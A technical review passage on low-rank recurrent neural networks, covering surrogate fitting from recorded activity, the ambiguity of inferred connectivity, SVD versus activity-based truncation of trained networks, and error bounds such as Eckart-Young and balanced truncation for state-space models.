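A researcher who has only recorded activity, or who can't make sense of a network's weights, can train a separate low-rank network to reproduce the activity. Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022), in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, call their version LINT, for Low-rank Inference from Neural Trajectories. The procedure is:

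1. Record the activity of the units over a set of trials, along with the inputs.
2. Create a rank-R network with one unit for each recorded unit, and give it the same inputs.
3. Adjust the mode vectors and input vectors by gradient descent to minimise the squared difference between recorded and reproduced firing rates, summed over units, time steps and trials.
4. Repeat with a higher R until the fit barely improves.

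The result is a low-rank surrogate with its own weights, fitted without using the weights of the network it imitates. The latent-variable equations are exact for the surrogate but are a hypothesis about the original network.

Valente and colleagues tested LINT on networks they had trained without a rank limit. A rank-one surrogate reproduced the activity of a network making context-dependent decisions, and a rank-two surrogate was enough for a task that required matching two stimuli across a delay. The surrogates also performed the tasks when connected to the original output weights, although they had not been trained to do so. SVD truncation of the original weight matrix needed rank four or five to match the activity as well on the first task, and much higher ranks under some other training settings. The surrogate needs fewer modes because it can use new weights. This shows that a rank-one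 network can produce the activity, but not whether the original network produces it in the same way.

Silencing units gave more direct evidence. In the rank-one surrogate, Valente and colleagues found two populations with strong weights from the context cues. Silencing either population impaired decisions in one context but not the other. Each surrogate unit corresponds to one unit in the original network, so they silenced the same units there and saw the same pattern. They could not have identified the two populations from the original network's input weights. The fitted data included no silenced trials, so the silencing experiment tested the proposed mechanism.

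They had no such check on recordings from two monkeys. Rank-one surrogates of 727 and 574 prefrontal neurons reached R² values of 0.66 and 0.57 on conditions left out of the fit, after averaging over trials and filtering. Silencing 570 of the 727 units in the first surrogate did not significantly affect its task performance. The prediction that the monkey could also do the task without the corresponding neurons has not been tested.

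LINT fits deterministic trajectories, but neural activity varies from trial to trial. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds noise to the latent variables. Its fitting method, variational sequential Monte Carlo, simulates many candidate trajectories, weights each by how well it fits the data, and resamples in favour of the better ones. It then adjusts the network to make the recording more probable. The method recovered the oscillation and noise level of a known rank-two network from that network's activity.

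Pals and colleagues modeled a minute of 64-channel EEG with three latent variables and matched the quality of earlier deterministic models that used 16. They suggest that simple dynamics with noise explain the signal as well as complicated deterministic chaos. The rank of a surrogate therefore depends partly on how much of the activity the model treats as noise. Their reduction to latent variables also requires the noise to enter only along the modes' output directions, so it would fail if each unit had independent noise.

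Pals and colleagues also showed how to find every fixed point exactly when the units are piecewise linear. If each of N units has one threshold, the thresholds can divide the full state space into 2ᴺ regions, each with its own set of linear equations. In a rank-two network without input, activity can reach at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 of these regions, so only their equations need to be solved. For 100 units, that is at most 5,051 regions instead of about 10³⁰. For a fixed rank R, the number of reachable regions grows no faster than Nᴿ.

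### Different weights, same activity

Many connectivity matrices can produce the same activity, which is the main objection to reading a mechanism from a surrogate. In the one-bit memory, for example, every entry of n was 1.5, but suppose we change it to 3 in half of the units and 0 in the rest. The average is still 1.5, so if all units start with the same activity, every unit behaves exactly as before, and recordings would not reveal the change. But silencing a quarter of the units can affect the two networks differently. In the original network, the strength falls to 1.125 and the network keeps the bit. In the altered network, the strength stays at 1.5 if the silenced units all have n = 0, but drops to 0.75 if they all have n = 3, and the network loses the bit.

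Valente and colleagues measured the ambiguity by fitting surrogates to 512-unit low-rank networks whose weights they knew:

| Task | Rank | Correlation of weights | Correlation of effective weights | Fit to activity (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision making | 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Context-dependent decision | 1 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Working memory | 2 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Matching two stimuli across a delay | 2 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.98 |

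The effective weights leave out any part of n that is perpendicular to both m and the input vectors. Kim, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues (2026) argue in *Identifying Connectivity Distributions from Neural Dynamics Using Flows* that leaving this part out is appropriate for linear units but can fail for nonlinear ones. The network multiplies n by φ(x), and when φ is tanh, φ(x) can lie outside the span of m and the input vectors, so the omitted part of n may affect the dynamics.

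Kim and colleagues identified the sources of the ambiguity. Activity determines the latent variables only up to a linear transformation, because M and N can change together without changing W. Once the latent variables are fixed, recordings of enough units can determine m and the input vectors if activity varies along every latent direction. The vector n is much harder to recover. In a large network, the dynamics depend on n only through its average over units with the same m and input weights, so n can otherwise vary, as in the altered memory.

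To see the consequences, they built a rank-two network with 1,000 units of four types and four stable states. LINT reproduced the stable states and recovered m, but the fitted n depended on the starting values, and clustering did not reveal the four types. Silencing one true type left the original network with two stable states, but silencing a cluster from the LINT surrogate did not have that effect. Valente and colleagues' silencing test probably worked better because their populations could be distinguished by their context-input weights, which activity constrains much more tightly than n.

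One option is to limit the rank, which leaves fewer matrices to choose from. In *JEDI*, a second network (a hypernetwork) generates a separate M and N for each trial. A version without the rank limit also closely reproduced the activity of a rank-five network, but it generalised much less well across tasks.

A rank limit doesn't remove the ambiguity, though. In another *JEDI* experiment, the network being imitated received sinusoidal inputs at 1 to 10 Hz, and the eigenvalues of the fitted matrices spread out as the input frequency rose. The fitted networks had no input term, so their recurrent weights had to generate the oscillation. Someone reading those weights could wrongly conclude that the imitated network generated the rhythm internally, when it came from the input.

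Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics*, added a different constraint, a penalty on statistical dependence between groups of latent variables. They tested it on simulated activity generated by two independent three-dimensional systems. All the methods compared recovered W about equally well, with correlations around 0.85, but they found different factors, and those from the penalised version matched the true ones best. The penalty helps only if the original system has nearly independent parts, and the researcher must choose the number and size of the groups in advance.

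Kim and colleagues instead estimate a distribution over weights. Their method, Connector, takes m and the input vectors from an ordinary surrogate and estimates the average n by regression. It then assumes as little as possible about the remaining variation, which for a given covariance means a Gaussian distribution. In the network with four types, Connector recovered the types and the effect of silencing one. But the activity doesn't determine the covariance of n, and Kim and colleagues got the accurate recovery by setting that covariance to its true value.

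Information about the wiring can also narrow the choice of model. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), an unconstrained model of a simulated zebrafish largely missed the connections from one population to another and relied on spurious recurrent activity. A model given a list of the existing connections, but not their strengths, recovered the pattern of their signs and sizes.

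Perturbing a system provides evidence that ordinary recordings lack. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives conditions under which recordings with stimulation determine a system's latent dynamics up to an affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift). Individual connection weights can remain ambiguous even under these conditions.

In an artificial network, researchers can silence any units in both the surrogate and the original. They can also train both further, since Ger and Barak showed that networks with identical outputs can diverge with further training. Testing both on unfamiliar inputs is also important. In the networks that Hawes and Nolan trained, a low-rank core generated the main pattern of activity, while additional modes carried corrections needed for accuracy and for new kinds of input. A surrogate fitted to familiar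 trials could reproduce the core but miss those corrections.

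## Truncating recurrent networks trained without a rank limit

Unlike fitting a surrogate, truncation works on the original weights, but it may discard something the network depends on. Krause and colleagues, and Hawes and Nolan, each truncated trained networks and ran the truncated versions, but they reached nearly opposite conclusions about the discarded part.

### Strong modes and useful modes

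Krause and colleagues trained twenty 100-unit networks on each of two tasks. In context-dependent integration, the network receives two signals and judges whether the cued one averages above or below zero. In sine wave generation, a constant input sets the frequency of the wave the network must produce. They then rebuilt the recurrent matrix from its k strongest SVD modes and counted performance as preserved if the output error was at most four times the intact network's. An example network for the first task needed 88 modes to meet this criterion, and one for the second needed 86.

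The error also rose and fell as modes were added. One integration network performed well on two conditions with 60 modes but failed on one of them with 61. In the intact network, activity started from a central region and moved to one end state for a positive answer and to another for a negative one. With 60 modes, it followed nearly the same paths, but with 61 it ended at the negative state in both conditions.

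To find the cause, they started both truncated networks from states where the intact network's activity barely moves, switched off the input and noise, and tracked the activity. The two networks differed substantially only in the region that activity crosses at the start of a trial. The difference there sent positive trials towards the wrong end state, and the later dynamics did not correct this.

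In the one-bit memory, the effect of a weight error depends on when it pushes κ. If κ is at 0 and an input pushes it up by 0.05, the memory settles at its positive value. If an error in the weights adds −0.06 near κ = 0, the net push is −0.01 and the memory settles at its negative value. Once the network holds a positive bit, the same push of −0.06 can't flip it, because that takes a negative push larger than 0.2.

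Restoring a mode can make a truncated network worse. SVD modes have perpendicular output directions, so restoring one never increases the total error in the next step from a given state. But it can increase the error along a single direction, because the contributions of the omitted modes may cancel there. Suppose mode 61 adds −0.06 along the direction that separates the two answers, and modes 62 to 100 together add +0.06. Omitting all 40 causes no error in that direction, but restoring only mode 61 leaves an error of 0.06.

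A mode can also be strong for reasons mostly unrelated to the task. Wan and Rosenbaum point out that if the weights of a random N-unit network have a non-zero average, the strength of one mode grows in proportion to N, while that of the next strongest grows as √N. If the average is negative, feedback suppresses activity along the strong mode.

### Operative dimensions

There were two possible explanations for the high counts. The task might really require nearly all of the matrix, or the SVD might divide the matrix along the wrong directions. To tell these apart, Krause and colleagues looked for operative dimensions, the directions whose removal most changes what the network does next. Their procedure is:

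1. Run the intact network, average its activity over repeated trials of each condition, and pick more than 100 evenly spaced states along the average paths.
2. At each state, take a direction a of length one and remove everything that W writes along it, which gives Ŵ = W − a aᵀW. Compute the next state with W and with Ŵ, and call the distance between the two Δf.
3. Find the a with the largest Δf. Then search for further directions perpendicular to those already found.
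4. Multiply each direction by its Δf and collect the results from all the states as the columns of a matrix L.
5. Take the SVD of L. Its output directions q₁, q₂ and so on, in order of strength, are the operative dimensions.

The reduced matrix keeps only what W writes along the first k of them:

W_k = q₁q₁ᵀW + … + q_k q_kᵀW

For the standard continuous-time network, step 3 requires no search. Removing the direction a from W changes the next state in proportion to |aᵀWφ(x)|, which is largest when a points along the recurrent input Wφ(x) and zero when a is perpendicular to it. Each sampled state therefore contributes exactly one direction, and the procedure amounts to a principal component analysis of the recurrent input (without subtracting the mean). The number of operative dimensions thus can't exceed the number of dimensions that φ(x) spans across the sampled states.

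The result can be very different from rank truncation. Suppose the matrix A has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), and φ(x) lies along (1, −1) at every state a network visits. A maps (1, −1) to (3, −1), so the only operative dimension lies along (3, −1), and keeping it preserves the output exactly at those states. Rank truncation would drop this direction first, because it is the output direction of A's weaker mode. However, A maps the unvisited input (1, 1) to (3, 9), which is perpendicular to (3, −1), so the reduced matrix maps that input to (0, 0).

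In the trained networks, 15 operative dimensions were enough for context-dependent integration and 29 for sine wave generation, by the same fourfold standard. These are column dimensions, which describe the output of W. A version of the method that removes input directions of W gave 27 row dimensions for integration and 41 for sine wave generation. On a harder task, classifying handwritten digits from one pixel at a time, 200-unit networks needed 58 column dimensions to keep 95% of their accuracy, whereas an example network needed more than 175 SVD modes.

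The reduced networks also closely followed the original paths of activity, which is better evidence of faithfulness than matching outputs. But the operative dimensions are not ordered by their importance to the task. Adding the first few often made performance worse, because they mostly matter for states late in the trial and the network also has to pass through the early ones.

### Dependence on the sampled states

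Krause and colleagues conclude that much of the trained matrix is functionally irrelevant. Their method can support this only for the states they sampled, and they note that the reduced matrix is designed to reproduce the dynamics only there. When they sampled random states instead of states along paths averaged over trials, the same number of dimensions performed much worse. Performance also dropped when they sampled too few states along the average paths. These paths are themselves an imperfect choice, because they can pass through states that no single trial visits and miss states that some trials do.

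When the operative dimensions were found from states in only one context, the reduced network performed poorly in the other. Dimensions found from trials with one answer, however, worked fairly well for trials with the other answer. The network apparently uses different parts of W to integrate evidence in each context. An auditor who sampled only one context would find no working mechanism for the other in the reduced network, and might wrongly conclude that the original network had none.

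The number of operative dimensions also grew with the demands of the task. Networks that generated up to five sine waves at once, each with its own input, had higher-dimensional activity and needed more operative dimensions to maintain their performance.

Much of W's high rank may come from its initialization. Its singular values changed little during training, and its initial rank strongly influenced its final rank. But trained networks can still depend on their initial weights, as Schuessler and colleagues showed by shuffling them. The operative dimensions account for this by keeping all of W's output along the chosen directions, whether it comes from the initial weights or from training.

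### Weak modes that correct errors

Small errors accumulate in Hawes and Nolan's track task. The track is 200 units long, and the agent must stop in a reward zone between positions 95 and 105. At each step it either stops or goes, and going moves it forward at a random speed. On the uncued half of the trials, it has to work out its position by adding up its speeds, which is called path integration. Hawes and Nolan trained 162 agents with different architectures and random seeds, about half of which learned the task well, and analysed one representative agent in detail. That agent had 512 ReLU units, which output zero whenever their total input is negative.

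The two largest modes had singular values averaging 5.2 times the mean of the rest. Activity along these two modes followed the agent's position and carried almost no information about speed. Five modes were enough to earn more than 75% of the reward at the speeds used in training, although the agent stopped too often after the zone. Earning more than 99% took at least 224 modes.

At new speeds, low-rank networks still did well on cued trials but did poorly on uncued ones. When Hawes and Nolan halved the speeds, a network with 128 modes earned no reward on uncued trials because it either never stopped or tended to overshoot the zone. When they doubled the speeds, a network with eight modes appeared to earn more on uncued trials than at normal speeds, yet low-rank networks consistently made their first stop too early. Only networks with more than 128 modes matched the full network's accuracy.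 Reward was a lenient measure because, during training, a correct stop earned 20 points and an unnecessary one lost only 0.2.

One experiment tested what the weak modes contribute by moving the agent at a constant speed and changing the speed for a single step. In the intact network, activity along the two leading modes overshot or undershot, depending on the position, and then returned to the correct value on the next step. Truncating the network to two modes just before that next step left the error uncorrected. Keeping four modes reduced the error, but matching the full network required more than 224.

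They also measured how the modes affect one another. If mode i reads v_i and writes u_i with strength σ_i, then activity along u_j drives mode i with weight

u_iᵀWu_j = σ_i v_iᵀu_j

The two leading modes drove themselves strongly and received many weak inputs from the others. Hawes and Nolan deleted some of the connections and ran the agent at half speed. Deleting the self-connection of either leading mode reduced uncued reward to zero, while deleting that of any mode they tested from the fourth onwards had no effect. Uncued reward also fell quickly to zero when they removed the inputs from later modes to either leading mode, but it stayed above 99% when they removed the inputs to later modes.

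The update equation shows that the two experiments interrupt different routes by which the weaker modes affect the leading ones. In the single-step test, the starting state came from the intact network, and truncation to two modes left both leading modes unchanged. Their recurrent input was therefore the same, and the missing modes could affect them within that step only by changing which units the ReLU set to zero. Deleting connections instead stopped activity along the weaker modes' directions from contributing to the leading modes' input. The correction seems to depend on both routes, neither of which is visible in the list of singular values.

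The same pattern appeared in two dimensions. Hawes and Nolan trained an agent to go through a maze to a reward zone that depended on a context cue, and then to an end point. The agent earned the maximum reward on cued trials with 16 modes, and on uncued trials as well with 64. But 64 modes did not fully summarize the network, because the agent still took much less efficient routes, especially without the cue. Its efficiency and the accuracy of its internal position kept improving as more modes were restored. After a one-step change in speed, the error along the leading mode stayed below 0.2 activity units in the full network and exceeded 1.0 in a network truncated to two modes.

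### How far the two findings conflict

Krause and colleagues describe most of the matrix as something close to leftover complexity, while Hawes and Nolan argue against treating the weaker modes that way. Both groups found that SVD truncation must keep many modes. They disagree about whether a small set of other directions would be enough, and one of Hawes and Nolan's experiments is relevant to that question.

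In that experiment, they held all but the first k principal components of the activity at their average values and fed the result back into the network. If P projects onto those k components and h is the activity, the recurrent input becomes WPh plus a constant. Since WP has rank at most k, the experiment effectively truncates W, using directions chosen from the activity, as the operative dimensions are. Fifteen components were enough for more than 99% of the reward at familiar speeds.

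| Task | Units | SVD modes needed | Directions needed when chosen from activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent integration | 100 | 88 | 15 |
| Sine wave generation | 100 | 86 | 29 |
| Handwritten digits | 200 | more than 175 | 58 |
| Track, familiar speeds | 512 | 224 | 15 |
| Track, new speeds | 512 | more than 128 | more than 35 |

The standards for success differ between rows, so the counts are only roughly comparable, but the track agent at familiar speeds fits the account of Krause and colleagues quite well. It needed 224 modes largely because modes were added in order of strength, and a matrix of much lower rank was enough when its directions suited the activity.

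The last row supports Hawes and Nolan. At new speeds, the number of components needed for more than 99% of the reward rose from 15 to more than 35. Holding the third component fixed seemed to matter only when the speeds differed from those in training, so it would have looked dispensable in an ablation at familiar speeds. Krause and colleagues evaluated their networks only on the input conditions used in training, with fresh noise, so weights that matter only under a distribution shift would have looked irrelevant.

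The tasks probably explain some of the difference too. In the integration task, activity ends up in one of two end states, which absorb small errors as long as the activity is heading for the right one. On an uncued track, nothing absorbs an error in position, so the network must correct it or stop in the wrong place. Precision alone doesn't seem to require a large share of the matrix's dimensions, though, since 29 were enough for the sine waves, with up to four times the original error.

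The most direct way to separate the two readings would be to find operative dimensions from the track agent's states at familiar speeds, then test the reduced network at half speed. Neither study did this. If the reduced network failed at half speed but worked once the sampled states included slow trials, the weights missing from the first version would be irrelevant to the familiar task but necessary for generalisation, and each reading would be right for different inputs.

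### Networks that learn with few modes

A network may not need high rank to generalise. In *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control*, Tumma, Lechner and colleagues (2023) limited the rank of networks before training them to play the video game Seaquest by imitating an expert's recorded play. They then tested the networks by having them play the game themselves. High-rank networks did best under familiar conditions, but low-rank versions of a gated architecture called a closed-form continuous-time network did best on average across five kinds of distribution shift.

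Tumma and colleagues argue that this robustness comes from the singular values of the recurrent weight matrix W. A disturbance *e* to the hidden state becomes *We* one step later, so a matrix with few large singular values passes on fewer disturbances. Low rank also tended to shorten the networks' memory, which may help in a game where the last few frames matter most. It would hurt performance on the uncued track, where the agent has to remember how far it has come.

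Beiran, Meirhaeghe and colleagues (2023), in *Parametric control of flexible timing through low-dimensional neural manifolds*, found a similar advantage under narrower conditions. Rank-two networks and networks without a rank limit both learned to produce a time interval set by the level of a constant input, and both generalized to levels between those used in training. When the input went above the training range, the rank-two networks correctly produced longer intervals, while the unconstrained networks stopped producing a usable output.

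The advantage of low rank disappeared when the networks had to measure the interval between two pulses and reproduce it later. Neither rank-three nor unconstrained networks could extrapolate beyond the intervals they had trained on. When the networks also received a constant input that indicated the range of intervals and could steer their dynamics, the rank-three networks extrapolated but the unconstrained ones still did not.

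A rank limit during training confines the network's computation to the available modes. Without one, training can spread the computation over hundreds of modes, and truncating the network afterwards may remove some that the computation depends on. The robustness of networks trained at low rank is therefore no evidence that a truncated network will be robust.

### Memories that need many directions

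Some tasks leave little room for a small matrix, however well someone chooses its directions. Dobson and Ragni study how many independent changes to past inputs can still affect the hidden state. They collect the sensitivity of the state at step t to every input so far in one matrix:

J_t = [∂h_t/∂x₁, ∂h_t/∂x₂, …, ∂h_t/∂x_t]

They call the rank of this matrix over time the temporal rank. It can't exceed the number of units, and it is a different quantity from the rank of the recurrent matrix W. In the discrete-time network,

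∂h_t/∂x_s = D_t W ∂h_{t−1}/∂x_s for every earlier step s,

where D_t is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of φ. So if W has rank k, at most k independent directions of change in the past can influence the present state, and truncating W to k modes imposes that limit.

But a high-rank W doesn't guarantee high temporal rank. Dobson and Ragni tested orthogonal recurrent matrices, which have full rank and singular values all equal to 1. The stable rank of J_t still levelled off well below the number of units, because the effects of different inputs became increasingly aligned. It levelled off sooner in ordinary networks.

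They compared the orthogonal and ordinary networks with one whose recurrent matrix shifts information along a chain of eight-unit blocks. New input enters the first block, and at every step each block passes its contents to the next, so inputs from different times never mix. In the copy task, the network receives ten symbols, waits 100 or 250 steps, and then has to repeat them. With the same number of units, only the shift network solved both versions. The orthogonal network came close to solving the 100-step version but then moved away from the solution during training, and the ordinary network diverged.

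The shift network also won on the adding problem, in which the network sees a long list of numbers and must return the sum of the two that carry a marker. That result says more about learning than about the rank the task requires. With v_t the number and m_t the marker (1 or 0), two ReLU units are enough:

a_t = ReLU(v_t + m_t − 1)

s_t = ReLU(s_{t−1} + a_{t−1})

The first unit passes on only marked numbers and the second adds up the earlier ones, so a_t + s_t is the required sum. The recurrent matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), so it has rank one. Training did not find a solution like this in the ordinary and orthogonal networks, even though they had far more than the two units it needs.

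The copying task is different because the network has to keep ten symbols separately readable. It could pack several into the digits of a single number, but a little noise would make them unreadable. For the 100-step version, the shift network has 960 units and a recurrent matrix of rank 952. All 952 non-zero singular values equal 1, so their sizes can't be used to choose which modes to drop first. Each mode can be taken as a single link between two units, and removing one erases part of every symbol that passes through it.

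## What rank-truncation theorems guarantee

Krause and colleagues, and Hawes and Nolan, had to run their truncated networks to find out what the discarded modes did. Several theorems bound the truncation error in advance for every input, which is necessary to support a claim that a model never behaves in some way. The theorems are correct, but they often bound a different error from the one that matters for such a claim.

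### One matrix

Let W have singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and let W_k be its truncation to the k strongest modes. By the Eckart-Young-Mirsky theorem, no matrix X of rank k or less is closer to W:

‖W − X‖ ≥ ‖W − W_k‖ = σ_{k+1}

Here ‖·‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. W_k is also the closest matrix of rank at most k in the Frobenius norm, where the distance is √(σ_{k+1}² + σ_{k+2}² + …).

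The proof for the spectral norm is short. The k + 1 strongest input directions of W span a (k + 1)-dimensional space. X has rank at most k, so it maps some unit vector in that space to zero. W maps the same vector to one of length at least σ_{k+1}, so the spectral norm of W − X is at least σ_{k+1}.

It follows that for any input x,

‖Wx − W_k x‖ ≤ σ_{k+1} ‖x‖

Truncating one matrix therefore changes its output by at most the first discarded singular value times the input's norm. An input along the first discarded mode reaches this limit.

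The limit applies to the absolute error, so a small weight error can still produce a large error relative to the output. Take the diagonal matrix W = diag(10, 0.1) and the input (0.01, 5). The output is (0.1, 0.5), or (0.1, 0) without the second mode. That mode holds only 0.01 of the total squared weight of 100.01, or 0.01%, but dropping it causes an error of length 0.5 in an output of length 0.51, which is 98%. This error is still within the theorem's limit of 0.1 times the input's length.

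Let p_i be the average squared size of the input along mode i's input direction. The modes' output directions are perpendicular, so mode i contributes σ_i² p_i to the average squared output. In the example, the strong mode contributes 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 and the weak one 0.01 × 25 = 0.25. Ranking modes by singular value assumes that all the p_i are equal. If C is the average of xxᵀ over some set of inputs, truncating WC^{1/2} instead of W and then undoing the factor C^{1/2} minimises the average squared output error on those inputs. Like the operative dimensions, modes chosen this way depend on the sampled inputs.

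An absolute limit on the error is sometimes enough to show that truncation is safe. Suppose the next stage is unaffected by the second output unless it exceeds 1, and no input has a norm above 6. The second output then never exceeds 0.6, so dropping the weak mode doesn't change what the next stage does. Proving this requires knowing how large the inputs can be and how large an error can be without affecting the next stage, and the singular values give neither.

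### Errors that feed back

In a recurrent network, each step adds a new error and passes on the old ones. Let h_t be the state of the original discrete-time network and ĥ_t that of the truncated one, starting from the same state. If φ has slope at most 1, as tanh does, then

‖h_t − ĥ_t‖ ≤ ‖(W − W_k) h_{t−1}‖ + ‖W_k (h_{t−1} − ĥ_{t−1})‖

The first term is the new error. It is at most e = σ_{k+1} H, where H is the greatest length the state reaches. The second is the old error after another multiplication by the weights, which can enlarge it by a factor of at most L = σ₁. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives

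‖h_t − ĥ_t‖ ≤ e (1 + L + L² + … + L^{t−1}) = e (L^t − 1)/(L − 1)

| Expansion factor L | Limit after 10 steps | Limit after 50 steps | Limit after any number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5e | 9.9e | 10e |
| 1 | 10e | 50e | none |
| 1.1 | 15.9e | about 1,160e | none |

A network with L below 1 is safe to truncate in this sense, but it can't hold a bit indefinitely. If two copies start in different states and receive the same inputs, the difference between their states is multiplied by at most L at every step, so it shrinks toward zero. Any network that can hold a bit indefinitely has L of at least 1, and the limit on its truncation error grows without bound as the number of steps increases.

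The limit can also be far larger than the actual error. The one-bit memory has a singular value of 1.5, so in its discrete-time version the limit after 50 steps is more than a billion times e. But near a stored value the units are partly saturated, and an error shrinks to about 39% of its size at each step, so small errors add up to no more than about 1.7e. Near zero, before the network has settled on a value, errors do grow, by a factor of up to 1.5 per step. The 61-mode network of Krause and colleagues went wrong in the corresponding region, at the start of a trial. A researcher can use the smaller factor only after showing that both networks stay in the region where it applies.

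### Reduced equations for nonlinear networks

Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022), in *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems*, bounded the error of describing a large nonlinear system by a few variables. Their theorem covers any smooth system in which units interact through a weight matrix, including models of epidemics and gut microbes. For a recurrent network, with time measured in units of τ, the equation is

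dx/dt = −x + φ(Wx)

(Wx then follows the standard continuous-time equation without input.) Let the columns of V_n be the input directions of the n strongest modes. The reduced description keeps only the n numbers X = V_nᵀx and replaces x by V_n X wherever it appears:

dX/dt = −X + V_nᵀ φ(W V_n X)

At a given state x, the true rate of change of X differs from this only because the reduction applies W without the part of x outside the n directions. W multiplies the length of that part by at most σ_{n+1}, so if φ has slope at most 1, the error in the rate of change is at most σ_{n+1}‖x‖. When n equals the rank of W, σ_{n+1} is zero and the reduction is exact, in agreement with the latent-variable equations. The general theorem has a second term when the units also influence their own rates of change in ways that differ from unit to unit. That term can be nonzero even if W has low rank.

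The theorem limits the error in the rate of change at one moment, but such errors accumulate over time. If the rate of change is wrong by at most ε and σ₁ is below 1, the same threshold as before, the error in X stays below ε/(1 − σ₁). Otherwise this argument gives no limit that holds for all time. Thibeault and colleagues describe their bound as intuitive and not necessarily tight.

In their simulations, reduced models with more variables better reproduced an epidemic's spread through a school and the activity of a worm's nervous system. They also tested a trained recurrent network with 669 units. The reduced model's oscillation approached the original's as its number of variables approached the rank of the weights. But they had first shrunk that network's singular values, which removed the weakest modes, to show the case where the reduction is exact.

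Thibeault and colleagues also showed that reducing the number of variables can make the equations more complicated, so a guarantee of small error doesn't ensure that the reduced model is easier to understand. In their epidemic model, each person's risk depends on pairwise contacts. After the reduction, each variable mixes information about nearly everyone, and the equations contain products of two variables, so interactions involve three variables at a time instead of two people.

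### Balanced truncation

The strongest guarantee is for linear systems, where it covers the output over an entire sequence. The system is

h_{t+1} = A h_t + B u_t

y_t = C h_t + D u_t

with input u, state h, output y and fixed matrices. Balanced truncation replaces the n state variables by a smaller number r. It requires the system to be stable, which means that every eigenvalue of A has magnitude below 1 and the state dies away without input. The standard theorem also assumes that inputs can reach every direction of the state and that every direction affects the output.

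Two matrices, called Gramians, measure how strongly they do so:

P = BBᵀ + A BBᵀ Aᵀ + A² BBᵀ (Aᵀ)² + …

Q = CᵀC + Aᵀ CᵀC A + (Aᵀ)² CᵀC A² + …

P is large along directions that inputs drive strongly, and Q along directions that strongly affect later outputs. The square roots of the eigenvalues of PQ are the Hankel singular values, η₁ ≥ η₂ ≥ …. The procedure changes coordinates so that P and Q become the same diagonal matrix, with the Hankel values on the diagonal, and then deletes the variables with the smallest ones. The reduced system is stable, and if both systems start at zero, their outputs satisfy

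‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ 2 (η_{r+1} + … + η_n) ‖u‖

where each length is taken over the whole sequence. The bound is due to Enns in 1984, according to *On the balanced truncation error bound and sign parameters from arrowhead realizations* (2020). There is a lower limit too. *A Balanced Truncation Primer* puts the worst-case error between the largest discarded Hankel value and twice the sum of all the discarded ones.

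A system with D = 0 and two separate variables, each with its own input and output, shows how this differs from ranking by weight. If a variable has recurrent weight a, input weight b and output weight c, its Hankel value is bc/(1 − a²), and removing it causes a worst-case error of bc/(1 − a) per unit of input.

| Variable | a | b | c | Hankel value | Worst-case error if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
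| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1.010 | 1.11 |

Removing variable 2 does eleven times as much damage as removing variable 1, because the input barely reaches variable 1. Choosing by the recurrent matrix alone would still mean keeping variable 1. Balanced truncation would remove it, with a guaranteed error of at most 2 × 0.053, or about 0.105.

The Hankel values combine size and use because they are the singular values of the matrix that maps all past inputs to all future outputs. Past inputs affect future outputs only through the n state variables, so this matrix has rank at most n, however long the sequence is. Rewriting the state in new coordinates leaves the Hankel values unchanged but generally changes the singular values of A. Two linear systems can therefore compute the same function and have quite different modes in A.

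The guarantee covers only outputs, so in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms it supports behavioural faithfulness for all inputs of limited size. It doesn't establish explanatory faithfulness, because each of the reduced system's state variables is a mixture of the original ones.

### State-space sequence models

Balanced truncation is now also used on state-space models, a family of neural networks that process sequences. Each layer contains a linear recurrence like the one above, with non-linear operations between layers. In many of these models A, B and C are fixed after training, so the theorem applies to the recurrence inside each layer, but not to the whole network.

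Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025), in *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, found that ordinary training produces Hankel values that fall off slowly. The theorem still holds for such a layer, but the sum of the discarded values is large. They then trained models with a penalty on the sum of the Hankel values, and compared test accuracy (in per cent) after balanced truncation:

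| Task | Ordinary training, 60% fewer variables | Ordinary training, 80% fewer | With penalty, 60% fewer | With penalty, 80% fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale photographs, pixel by pixel | 71 | 21 | 82 | 81 |
| Handwritten digits | 91 | 11 | 99 | 99 |
| Film reviews | 71 | 51 | 87 | 87 |
| Path-X (are two points connected?) | 56 | 50 | 88 | 54 |

Chance is 10% on the first two tasks and 50% on the others. So a guarantee can be useless for one network and useful for another with the same architecture, depending on how they were trained. The penalty can't help with an existing model, because changing a linear system's coordinates doesn't affect its Hankel values.

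Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025) instead truncated models early in training and let training continue, in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*. On an image task, models cut from 384 state variables to about 93 reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for the full model and 81.8% for models trained at the smaller size from the start. The method had no advantage on several other tasks. As with fine-tuning after truncation, the smaller model's accuracy is weak evidence of how the larger one works.

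The theorem doesn't cover Mamba and Mamba-2, two widely studied state-space language models, because they are selective, meaning that they compute B, C and the rate of decay from each token. *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models* (Bhattacharya, 2026) measured how this affects truncation. In the original Mamba, the state variables don't interact, so a layer's output is the sum of their contributions, and the error from dropping any of them can be computed exactly for a given text. Bhattacharya kept half of the variables, chosen either once from calibration texts or anew for each passage of 1,024 tokens. In the most affected layer of each model, the fixed choice caused about twice as much error as the fresh one. The comparison favours the fresh choice, because it was based on the same passage used to measure the error. The result still shows that the variables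 that matter differ between prose, code and technical text, so a set that is safe to drop for one kind of text may not be safe to drop for another.

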